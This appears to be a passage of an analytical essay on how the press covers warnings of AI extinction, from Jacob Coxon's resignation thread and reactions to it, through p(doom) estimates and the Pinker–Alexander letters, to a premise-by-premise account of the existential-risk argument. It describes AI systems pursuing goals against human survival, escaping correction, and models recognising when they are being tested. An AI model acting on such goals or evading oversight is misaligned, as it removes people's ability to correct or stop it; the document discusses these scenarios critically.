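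People who talk a lot about AI are not necessarily persuasive. Sanchis also reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, in which academics were the most trusted voices on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted. Although executives did far more of the talking in the 2026 coverage, journalists assigned responsibility for AI most often to governments and regulators (35%), slightly ahead of AI companies (32%). *Framing Generative AI* (2026), a study of elite American news media in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, examines both whom journalists quote and whom they hold responsible.

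CARMA advises companies on communications, so it has a commercial reason to show that executives' media profiles matter. That motive is a good reason to ask how CARMA chose its outlets and categories, but it does not show that the counts are wrong. Dismissing them for that reason alone would be attacking the speaker instead of the claim.

### Musk against Zuckerberg, 2017

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that he kept sounding the alarm about AI, but that people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Zuckerberg answered in an online broadcast that talk of doomsday was irresponsible and calls to slow down AI were questionable. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

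The exchange, which an opinion article in Quartz described as a clash of tech titans, fits all four complaints to some degree. It was between two men who both ran companies that relied on AI. Each man's view made headlines because he was famous, though he gave very little argument for it.

In their quarrel, Zuckerberg predicted that AI would greatly improve people's lives within five to ten years, and Musk warned that people would react too late to a danger they had not yet seen. Both could be right, because a technology can improve lives for ten years and then become dangerous. Their actual disagreement was over whether to slow AI down or regulate it before it had done visible harm. A reader who only wanted to know who was winning could easily miss that disagreement.

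Musk's reply about Zuckerberg's understanding of AI counts as a personal attack, because Zuckerberg could have known little about the subject and still been right about its benefits.

The writer in Quartz wanted a discussion free of "hyperbole and corporate gamesmanship", but also reduced the debate to personalities. The writer accused Musk of seeking attention and trying to slow down his competitors, and Zuckerberg of wanting good publicity, but hardly discussed whether people might lose control of AI. The writer proposed focusing on other people instead, such as data scientists who predict Zika outbreaks. They would have known more about the current uses of AI, but not necessarily more about Musk's long-term worry.

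### The superintelligence statement, 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed the statement, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

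Many headlines led with Harry and Meghan, so people who saw only those headlines could reasonably think the story was about celebrities. The list of signatories was much broader, unlike the 2017 exchange, which was between two men.

Even without its signatories' names, the 2025 statement on superintelligence proposes a policy with two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. People can argue about how many scientists make a consensus and who would measure public support. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 contained no such policy for readers to assess. But the 2025 statement did little to explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, and a prince's signature does not help explain it.

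The prince's signature is some evidence of public support, since his opinion counts as much as anyone else's on that question. A list that includes both Bannon and Rice also suggests that the worry crosses party lines. A good opinion poll would be much stronger evidence, because organisers choose whom they invite to sign.

### What Jacob Coxon wrote

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, was unknown to the public when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed it was more transparent about safety, according to NDTV's *Meet Jacob Coxon, Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Sparked A Debate On AI Safety*.

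Coxon announced his departure in a seven-post thread on X. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ published a translation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Coxon wrote that both companies were behaving irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He predicted that their systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform a field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He also said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but admitted their fear in private.

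He then took up the obvious question of why they keep building it if they believe this. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but thought they had to get there first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. Coxon called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should start. He was hopeful that American laboratories could agree to limit the pace of development, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made this easier. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

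The thread contains testimony, a prediction and a proposal. Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues thought, but he supported the prediction much less well. He had watched AI progress from the inside, yet he did not explain how a system that could hack anything would go on to kill everyone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) fairly summarizes his main point, which was that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

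### How far it spread

The thread had more than 90 million views within 24 hours, according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, a profile of Coxon in Austria's Kleine Zeitung. Later figures differ mainly because writers checked at different times. Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million on 10 September in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. The blogger paddo (2026) found 169 million on 13 September in *I Agree With Jacob*, and Kleine Zeitung reported 171 million a few days later. Kleine Zeitung treated this as the number of readers, which is almost certainly too high because X can count the same person more than once.

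Earlier resignations with much the same message got far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. He notes that more senior people than Coxon had given such warnings since 2023. Coxon's standing therefore cannot explain why so many people saw his post. Unlike Musk and Harry, who were already famous, Coxon became famous because of his warning.

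### Who agreed and who did not

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied on X, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

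Hubinger agreed with Coxon less closely than it sounded. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, only a few years away, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. Whatever its value as a forecast, Hubinger's personal estimate was good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believed, because Hubinger could speak with authority about his own beliefs and those of his team.

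On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace of development. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he also said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and had criticised the industry as a whole. This account is hard to reconcile with a thread in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but it had some basis. According to Mint, Coxon had told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew.

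As paddo points out, Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress. The headline quotation shows that they agreed about the danger but leaves out their disagreement about what to do.

At an investment conference on 10 September, Huang called Coxon's warning "deeply untrue", arrogant and dismissive of the industry's safety work, according to an investor who attended and was quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*. Huang later told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science.

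The interviewer Ezra Klein then asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang answered (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang was right that Hinton's reputation doesn't make his estimate a measurement, and Hinton himself had told CNN in August that such estimates were a wild guess. But Huang's reputation isn't evidence either, and if nobody can calculate the risk, nobody has shown that it is small. Huang came closer to an argument when he added that people who predict doom have a horrible track record. Failed forecasts are a reason to trust the same people's next forecast less, provided the critic says which forecasts failed.

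Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, questioned Coxon's expertise. Kleine Zeitung quotes him comparing asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. This is a reasonable objection, up to a point, to Coxon's prediction, which needs more than experience in pretraining to support it. But it doesn't weaken his testimony, because a technician who had spent three years at two air-conditioning companies would be a good witness to what people there said about the climate.

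Other critics looked at Coxon's connections. Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had long feared AI and had timed his exit with the help of a network linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Goertzel, an AI researcher, granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. There was some planning. Coxon told CNN that he had revised the thread several times with a friend, and he said he had asked about ten people to share it. According to paddo, sceptics found that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first post.

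Goertzel's allegations, even if all true, would not change the chance of a disaster. They would give journalists good reason to look for sources outside Coxon's network, and readers good reason not to picture a lone programmer who had a sudden change of heart.

Favourable coverage also focused on Coxon himself. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and treated this as a sign of how serious his concerns were. It also noted that he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his concerns were justified, since sincere people are often wrong.

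### Profiles of Coxon and complaints about the coverage

Journalists soon turned to Coxon himself. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* described his tortoiseshell glasses, his brief attempt at commodity trading and his years among London's "rationalists", an intellectual community. NDTV reported that his parent was a professor of medieval German literature and that he had won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) said he posted the thread from a park bench in San Francisco.

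None of these details helps a reader judge whether AI could kill everyone. Other parts of the profiles are more useful. NDTV reported that the Hugging Face attack had made Coxon nervous, that he had taken his concerns to his bosses, and that he had considered a safety job at Anthropic but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. This helps explain why someone who thought Anthropic was the better company still left it. His reasons would be clear without the medals and the park bench, but the profiles contain little about how a catastrophe would happen.

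Headlines had less room for reasons. The headline of *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (Bolt, 2026) gave Huang's name and verdict and identified Coxon only as a 27-year-old whose resignation terrified the public, without giving either man's reasons.

Some journalists thought Coxon had given them too little to report. Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague and lacked proof. Coxon had not named a project to shut down or a leader who should resign, or published emails showing that executives had ignored warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

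The complaint is fair about the prediction. Millions of people read that they might be dead by the end of the decade, with no explanation of how. It is less fair about the rest of the thread. Forlini was asking for what a whistleblower would provide, and Coxon rejected that label. He told an interviewer that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Emails might have strengthened that claim, but confirmation from Hubinger and others who still worked at Anthropic provided much of the same support. Coxon had also suggested a possible measure, the temporary ban, though he did not explain how it would work.

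Linehan (2026) found in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". The question in his title is natural for readers who have heard Hubinger's estimate and Huang's dismissal without the grounds for either, because they can only choose between the two men.

### The case for personalisation

An individual can draw attention to an issue when a collective statement does not. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who were all better placed than Coxon to speak for the industry. Lichtenberg found that neither the letter nor any of the earlier resignations produced as quick and bipartisan a political response as Coxon's thread. Within about 48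 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

The attention also reached people who did not normally follow AI. A friend of Forlini's who reports on arts and culture asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. The conversation had begun with a stranger's resignation and moved straight to that question. Forlini had never seen the subject come up before in that group of friends, none of whom covered technology.

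A named person resigning publicly was not enough by itself, since Leike and Sharma had done the same. Forlini suggests that people were more willing to listen after the Hugging Face attack and were already worried about jobs and data centres. She also mentions Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick reply. paddo gives most of the credit to the colleagues who confirmed his account. These things happened at almost the same time, so a single episode cannot show how much each contributed.

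Insiders also know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what a company's researchers say to one another. This knowledge can contradict a simple story as well as support it. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is as informative as his warning, and it came out because a journalist interviewed him. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which he had once thought of as science fiction. However, he had spent only four months at Anthropic and was describing the colleagues he knew, not the whole staff.

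Named people can be held to account. A small number of executives decide how fast their companies develop AI, so what they have said and promised is part of the subject. Because CNN asked Amodei about Coxon by name, viewers could compare his description of the thread with the thread itself. Journalists also press executives over job losses. In Sanchis's count, 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI appeared in the context of layoffs, and 52% of the articles linking them to layoffs were negative.

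Focusing on individuals works best for decisions that one person controls. Amodei can decide whether Anthropic lets outside evaluators examine its models, and the public can blame him if it does not. But he has no control over whether OpenAI or a Chinese company slows down. If he resigned in protest, as Coxon did, his successor would still face the same competitors.

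## Whether a speaker's motives count against a warning

Many people answer warnings of extinction by asking who profits from them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who fears AI himself, lists three suspicions about the AI companies. One is that the warnings make their products look impressive, since an AI system that could kill everyone would seem able to do office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts the press from plagiarism and water use. The most popular, he says, is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets governments to write rules in its favour. If AI is too dangerous for most firms to build, a few large ones might have the market to themselves.

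A speaker's motives, like their reputation, are relevant to claims the public has to take on trust, but not to arguments anyone can check. Most warnings about AI contain both.

### The case for discounting the warnings

The marketing and regulatory-capture arguments have the same steps:

1. An AI company gains when people think its products are dangerously powerful, because this impresses customers and investors or leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
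2. The warnings come when the companies need attention, money or favourable rules.
3. People who gain from a claim will often make it whether or not they believe it.
4. So the public should discount the warnings.

A danger can be real even when the people warning about it gain from the warning. Fire is dangerous, for example, even though companies that sell smoke alarms gain from the fear of it. A speaker's motives therefore don't justify the further conclusion, which some critics draw, that there is no danger.

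Critics on the left made the argument popular, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance had made versions of it by the end of 2024. Cruz had evidently become less dismissive by the time Coxon resigned.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone. He was dismayed that journalists had hardly asked where the claims of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger came from, and assumed that people who build a technology must know best. Ball also wrote that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. If so, they are not lying to sell a product, and his complaint is about how they came to their belief. A belief that comes from vanity or films can still be true. But Ball is right to criticise the journalists. If a programme gives Hubinger's job as the reason to accept his estimate, viewers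 should ask what that job qualifies him to know.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* pointed out that most insiders who predict doom go on working at the companies. The article suggested that they want the public to treat AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it and never about whether to. It mentioned marketing and ego as motives, but allowed that the insiders might believe what they say. Coxon reported a reason for staying from Anthropic, which is that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. Someone who fears AI could consistently stay for that reason, although it is also a convenient belief for a well-paid person.

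### Whether the companies gain

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks AI companies' incentives contradict the theory that their warnings are marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to grow fast to justify their share prices, but in September 2026 politicians used warnings from Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. If the warnings were marketing, Kantrowitz wrote, they were a massive failure. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcast host Liron Shapira lists some of what followed that autumn, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation of both companies and Senate testimony about AI agents.

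Bad results don't prove good intentions, since a marketing campaign can fail, but these results were easy to foresee. Kantrowitz's reply is less persuasive for 2023, when a warning did a company much less harm and a reputation for building something momentous may have helped it recruit staff and raise money.

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears of AI, which they presumably would not do if fear sold AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies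 like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

The theory also fits poorly with the timing of the warnings. Alexander links to the record of an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

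Both men then put more weight on the benefits as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go. A cynic can explain Altman's change by saying that fear was useful while OpenAI was recruiting as a safety-minded laboratory and became a nuisance once it had products to sell. That doesn't explain what Amodei said in 2013, when he had nothing to sell, although a company can still choose when to repeat an old and sincere belief.

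As for regulatory capture, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, the first serious attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. That is evidence against the idea that they want regulation in general, but a company can oppose one law and want another that suits it better.

The best way to find out whether a rule favours large companies is to read it. Suppose a law makes every developer of a large model pay $5 million for outside tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford this, while a start-up with $10 million would have to spend half its money. Exempting small developers would remove most of that advantage. Anyone can work this out without knowing whether the people who proposed the law are greedy, and can check the companies' own proposals for slowing AI down in the same way.

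### How much sincerity is worth

A mechanic who says a car needs new brakes has a motive to say so. Her motive matters if she only asks the customer to trust her, because the customer then has to judge how likely she would be to say the same about good brakes. It no longer matters once she shows the customer a brake pad worn down to the metal.

The same judgement can be written as a formula:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere speaker gives the warning ÷ chance that an insincere one does)

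A hypothetical listener thinks a speaker is as likely to be sincere as not. The speaker issues a warning in a press release, which the listener thinks a sincere person is twice as likely to do as an insincere one. The odds of sincerity rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so the listener is 67% confident that the speaker is sincere. If the speaker instead gives up a fortune to issue the warning, which a sincere person might be eight times as likely to do, the odds become 8:1 and the confidence 89%. A more suspicious listener, who started at 20%, would reach 33% after the press release or 67% after the sacrifice.

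Real sacrifices are harder to assess. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million. But Kantrowitz notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. He doesn't think this invalidates their warnings. In the example, such gains might reduce the ratio from eight to four, and the listener's confidence from 89% to 80%.

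A speaker's sincerity does not make a warning true, and it may not even make it much more likely to be true. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, and thinks sincere experts are twice as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real, while insincere ones would issue it either way. A warning from a speaker known to be sincere would raise the listener's belief to 18%, and one from a known liar would leave it at 10%. If the listener is 67% confident that the speaker is sincere, the belief rises to about 15%; at 89% confidence, it rises to about 17%. The added confidence in the speaker's motives makes a difference of only two percentage points, and a larger change would require evidence about AI itself.

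### Motives of outsiders and sceptics

Many people who warn about extinction don't work for AI companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company post. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton is an imperfect example of an independent voice because he worked at Google until 2023, but he left to speak more freely.

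Critics have attributed motives to the outsiders as well. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk to money from three donors in the effective altruism and rationalist movements: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, later a convicted felon. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

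Those are good questions for a reporter, but the payments don't show that anyone bought an opinion. A donor who fears extinction will pay people to study it, just as a donor who fears malaria will pay for mosquito nets. Weiss-Blatt also writes that the scenarios are full of holes but that the validity of the claims "hardly matters" by now, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the warnings are right.

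Her research is more useful for judging how many people reached the same view independently. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as saying that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If twenty people learned an argument from the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions. This could explain some of the agreement among company heads, but it is a weaker explanation for the survey results, since the researchers qualified by presenting papers, regardless of their social ties.

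Sceptics have interests too. Jensen Huang, who called the fear of doom unscientific, sells the chips that AI companies need. Alexander remarks in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. This remark is itself an argument from motive, which Alexander's essay opposes. LeCun's company is a reason not to take his reassurance on trust, but his arguments still have to be answered like anybody else's.

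Some attacks are about loyalty instead of money. Shapira's notes mention a May 2026 essay in which the writer Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark and another critic of AI as stooges of China. News outlets have their own reason to favour alarm. Weiss-Blatt reports that Steve Rose of the *Guardian* found that "AI worst case scenarios" drew five times as many readers as "AI best case scenarios". One pair of articles proves little about news in general, but those figures would tempt an editor to commission more articles about worst cases.

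### What a p(doom) reports

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that everyone in the technology world and the communities around it has a different one.

The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different things. Alexander collected the estimates of Hinton, Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a safety non-profit. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) gives Alexander's own estimate in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, whose author co-wrote a book on AI risk, reports the result of a formal risk assessment.

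| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | about 80% | AI kills everyone |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | doom shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity |
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | AI causes human extinction, with no date |
| Formal risk assessment | 12.8% | extinction by 2070 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
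| Median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers | 5% | extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years |

Hubinger's 10% and the risk assessment's 12.8% aren't directly comparable, because their deadlines are decades apart. If the risk were 10% every decade, the total by 2070 would be about 37%. Christiano's figure is conditional on somebody building human-level AI, so someone who doubts that will ever happen could agree with him and still have a low p(doom). The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 14.4%, almost three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Even one person's figure can vary. The Hinton estimate that Ezra Klein put to Huang was a 10% to 20% chance of societal collapse.

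A person who gives a probability of human extinction is reporting a state of mind. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by counting how often it rained on the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Survival past a deadline would provide a little evidence, but only after years, and only if the forecaster named a date. An 80% chance of extinction by that date implies a 20% chance of survival, while a 10% chance of extinction implies a 90% chance of survival, so survival would be 4.5 times as likely on the lower estimate.

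Kantrowitz calls the risk completely unquantifiable and says adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Pinker has described such estimates as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Pinker's episode of Michael Shermer's podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), also covered where the precise-sounding odds come from.

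A name and a dramatic event can make an estimate of P(doom) look stronger than it is. Another of Shapira's podcast episodes is titled *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. The researcher, Alex Turner, left over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though a reader of the title would guess that he resigned because of the 25%. He also thinks technical work on AI safety is going better than expected.

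There are still good reasons to ask for a number. Two people can both call the risk "serious" when one means 1% and the other 60%, and they will want very different policies. Other people can also criticize a number in detail if the speaker shows how he or she got it. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk from 2023, ends with an estimate but mostly explains what went into it. The speaker reported that listeners most often said they felt able to think about the question themselves "rather than deferring".

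The assessment that produced the 12.8% figure came with charts and diagrams of how a catastrophe might unfold. A critic can dispute one branch of such a diagram and see how much the total changes, which is impossible with a figure from an interview. The result still depends on the guesses that went into it. The co-author found the result dire but later became more hopeful.

### The Pinker–Alexander letters

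In autumn 2026 Pinker and Alexander exchanged long open letters in which they argued about AI and about each other's behaviour. Pinker had mixed arguments about AI with criticism of people before. In a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. This is a proper argument, because if a disaster requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only 17%. An opponent can reply that the steps are more likely than that, or that there are several routes to the same disaster. But Pinker also wrote that the AI-risk community shared this bad habit, and some of its members, with rationalists and effective altruists, which has no bearing on how likely the steps are.

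On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous often enough, and challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because he thought debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs.

Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping other people to say, that men fear AI because they are men and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker answered that he had never called Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and wrote that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. He is right that "preposterous" is a judgement on the scenarios, but remarks about sex and lifestyle would be attacks on people, and if Pinker spread them he broke his own rule. Anyone can check his old posts to see whether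 he did, but that won't help them judge how dangerous AI is.

Alexander replied in a letter, calling Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. He promised to address Pinker's arguments first and his honor afterwards, which at least lets readers judge the two separately.

Pinker and Alexander first argued about intelligence. Pinker holds that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the exact definition, and that later models will probably pass people in the same way. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation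 in AI systems' scores on a typical test. He added that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy.

Alexander has the stronger argument on whether abilities rise together, but the general factor doesn't settle Pinker's point about experiments. However well an AI system reasons about a new drug, somebody still has to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

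Alexander also reviewed Pinker's earlier forecasts. In 2022 both had joined a debate about language models that could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This criticism is fair because it concerns how far to trust Pinker's next forecast about AI's abilities. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of his letter, Pinker had already conceded part of it, admitting that he had underestimated both what language models would be able to do and how recklessly companies would release them.

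Pinker's other main argument is that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion of the 2022 debate, quotes him mocking the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters objected that he had misunderstood his opponents, whose argument, as in the paper-clip example, doesn't depend on a wish to dominate.

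In his second letter, on 23 November, Pinker quoted the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He noted drily that 2027 was about six weeks away. In the scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030, so the joke makes the forecast look closer to failure than it is.

Robbins, who judged the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, complained that the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they disagreed about. Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, legal liability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, because he doubts the safety engineering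 will be ready in time.

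## What the phrase "sentient AI killing humanity" assumes

Pinker's joke about a machine with a lust for domination is a version of a common objection, that machines have no feelings and so can't hate us or want us dead. That is a fair answer to the phrase "sentient AI killing humanity", but it doesn't address the argument that worried researchers make.

Anyone who uses the phrase makes four claims at once:

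- The system feels something.
- It pursues goals.
- Its goals conflict with ours.
- It can kill everyone.

The serious argument for existential risk depends on claims about an AI system's goals, its conflict with humans and its ability to kill them, but not on whether the system feels anything.

Sentience is the capacity to feel. Goal-directedness is behaviour that reliably steers towards an outcome, with or without feeling. A chess program steers towards checkmate and finds another attack if its opponent blocks the first, but few people think it enjoys winning. A newborn baby feels hunger and pain but can't plan.

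The phrase "sentient AI killing humanity" leaves out the risk from AI that isn't sentient. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI system will wipe out humanity, and a 30% chance that any such system would be sentient. If sentience doesn't affect what the system does, the phrase covers only 3 of those 10 percentage points. If philosophers then proved that no machine can be sentient, the phrase would describe something impossible, but the chance of extinction would still be 10%.

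### The argument, premise by premise

The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, puts the argument in a sentence: a very advanced system set on its own goals may have both a motive and an opportunity to get rid of any obstacle, including humanity. At greater length, it runs like this:

1. People will build AI systems that are much better than they are at the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science.
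2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods and choose their own steps.
3. At least one of them will pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival or human control.
4. That system will be able to kill everyone or take power from people for good.
5. People will not correct it or stop it in time.
6. Therefore AI is an existential risk.

Critics dispute every premise behind the phrase. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing on the subject. They searched two large databases of scholarly papers in September 2024 and found 233 results. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They often don't say how many papers share a weakness. They also left out books and blogs, where writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed much of the argument.

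Progress might stall before AI systems become that capable. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the review, doubts that machine intelligence will grow ever faster until it exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. He argues that chips are getting harder to shrink, research yields less for the same effort, and the laws of physics eventually limit any way of improving AI. He thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence. But the limit on AI may not be anywhere near the human level, and the argument doesn't require runaway growth. The philosopher Leonard Dung, also in the review, thinks an AI system would only have to outperform people in some strategically important fields.

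Recent progress also supports the premise. In November 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* notes that mathematics suits AI especially well because researchers can reliably check the answers. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do well at persuasion or military planning.

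Other critics reject the talk of goals. Tech Policy Press' *Suffering Is Real. AI Consciousness Is Not* compares two open letters, one that arouses fear of superintelligent AI "agents" and one that asks for sympathy with suffering AI "patients". It objects that both rely on readers' readiness to see a person in a machine. A researcher at a leading AI laboratory, interviewed in 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality*, described language models as a cacophony of ten million personalities, probably without any overarching goal.

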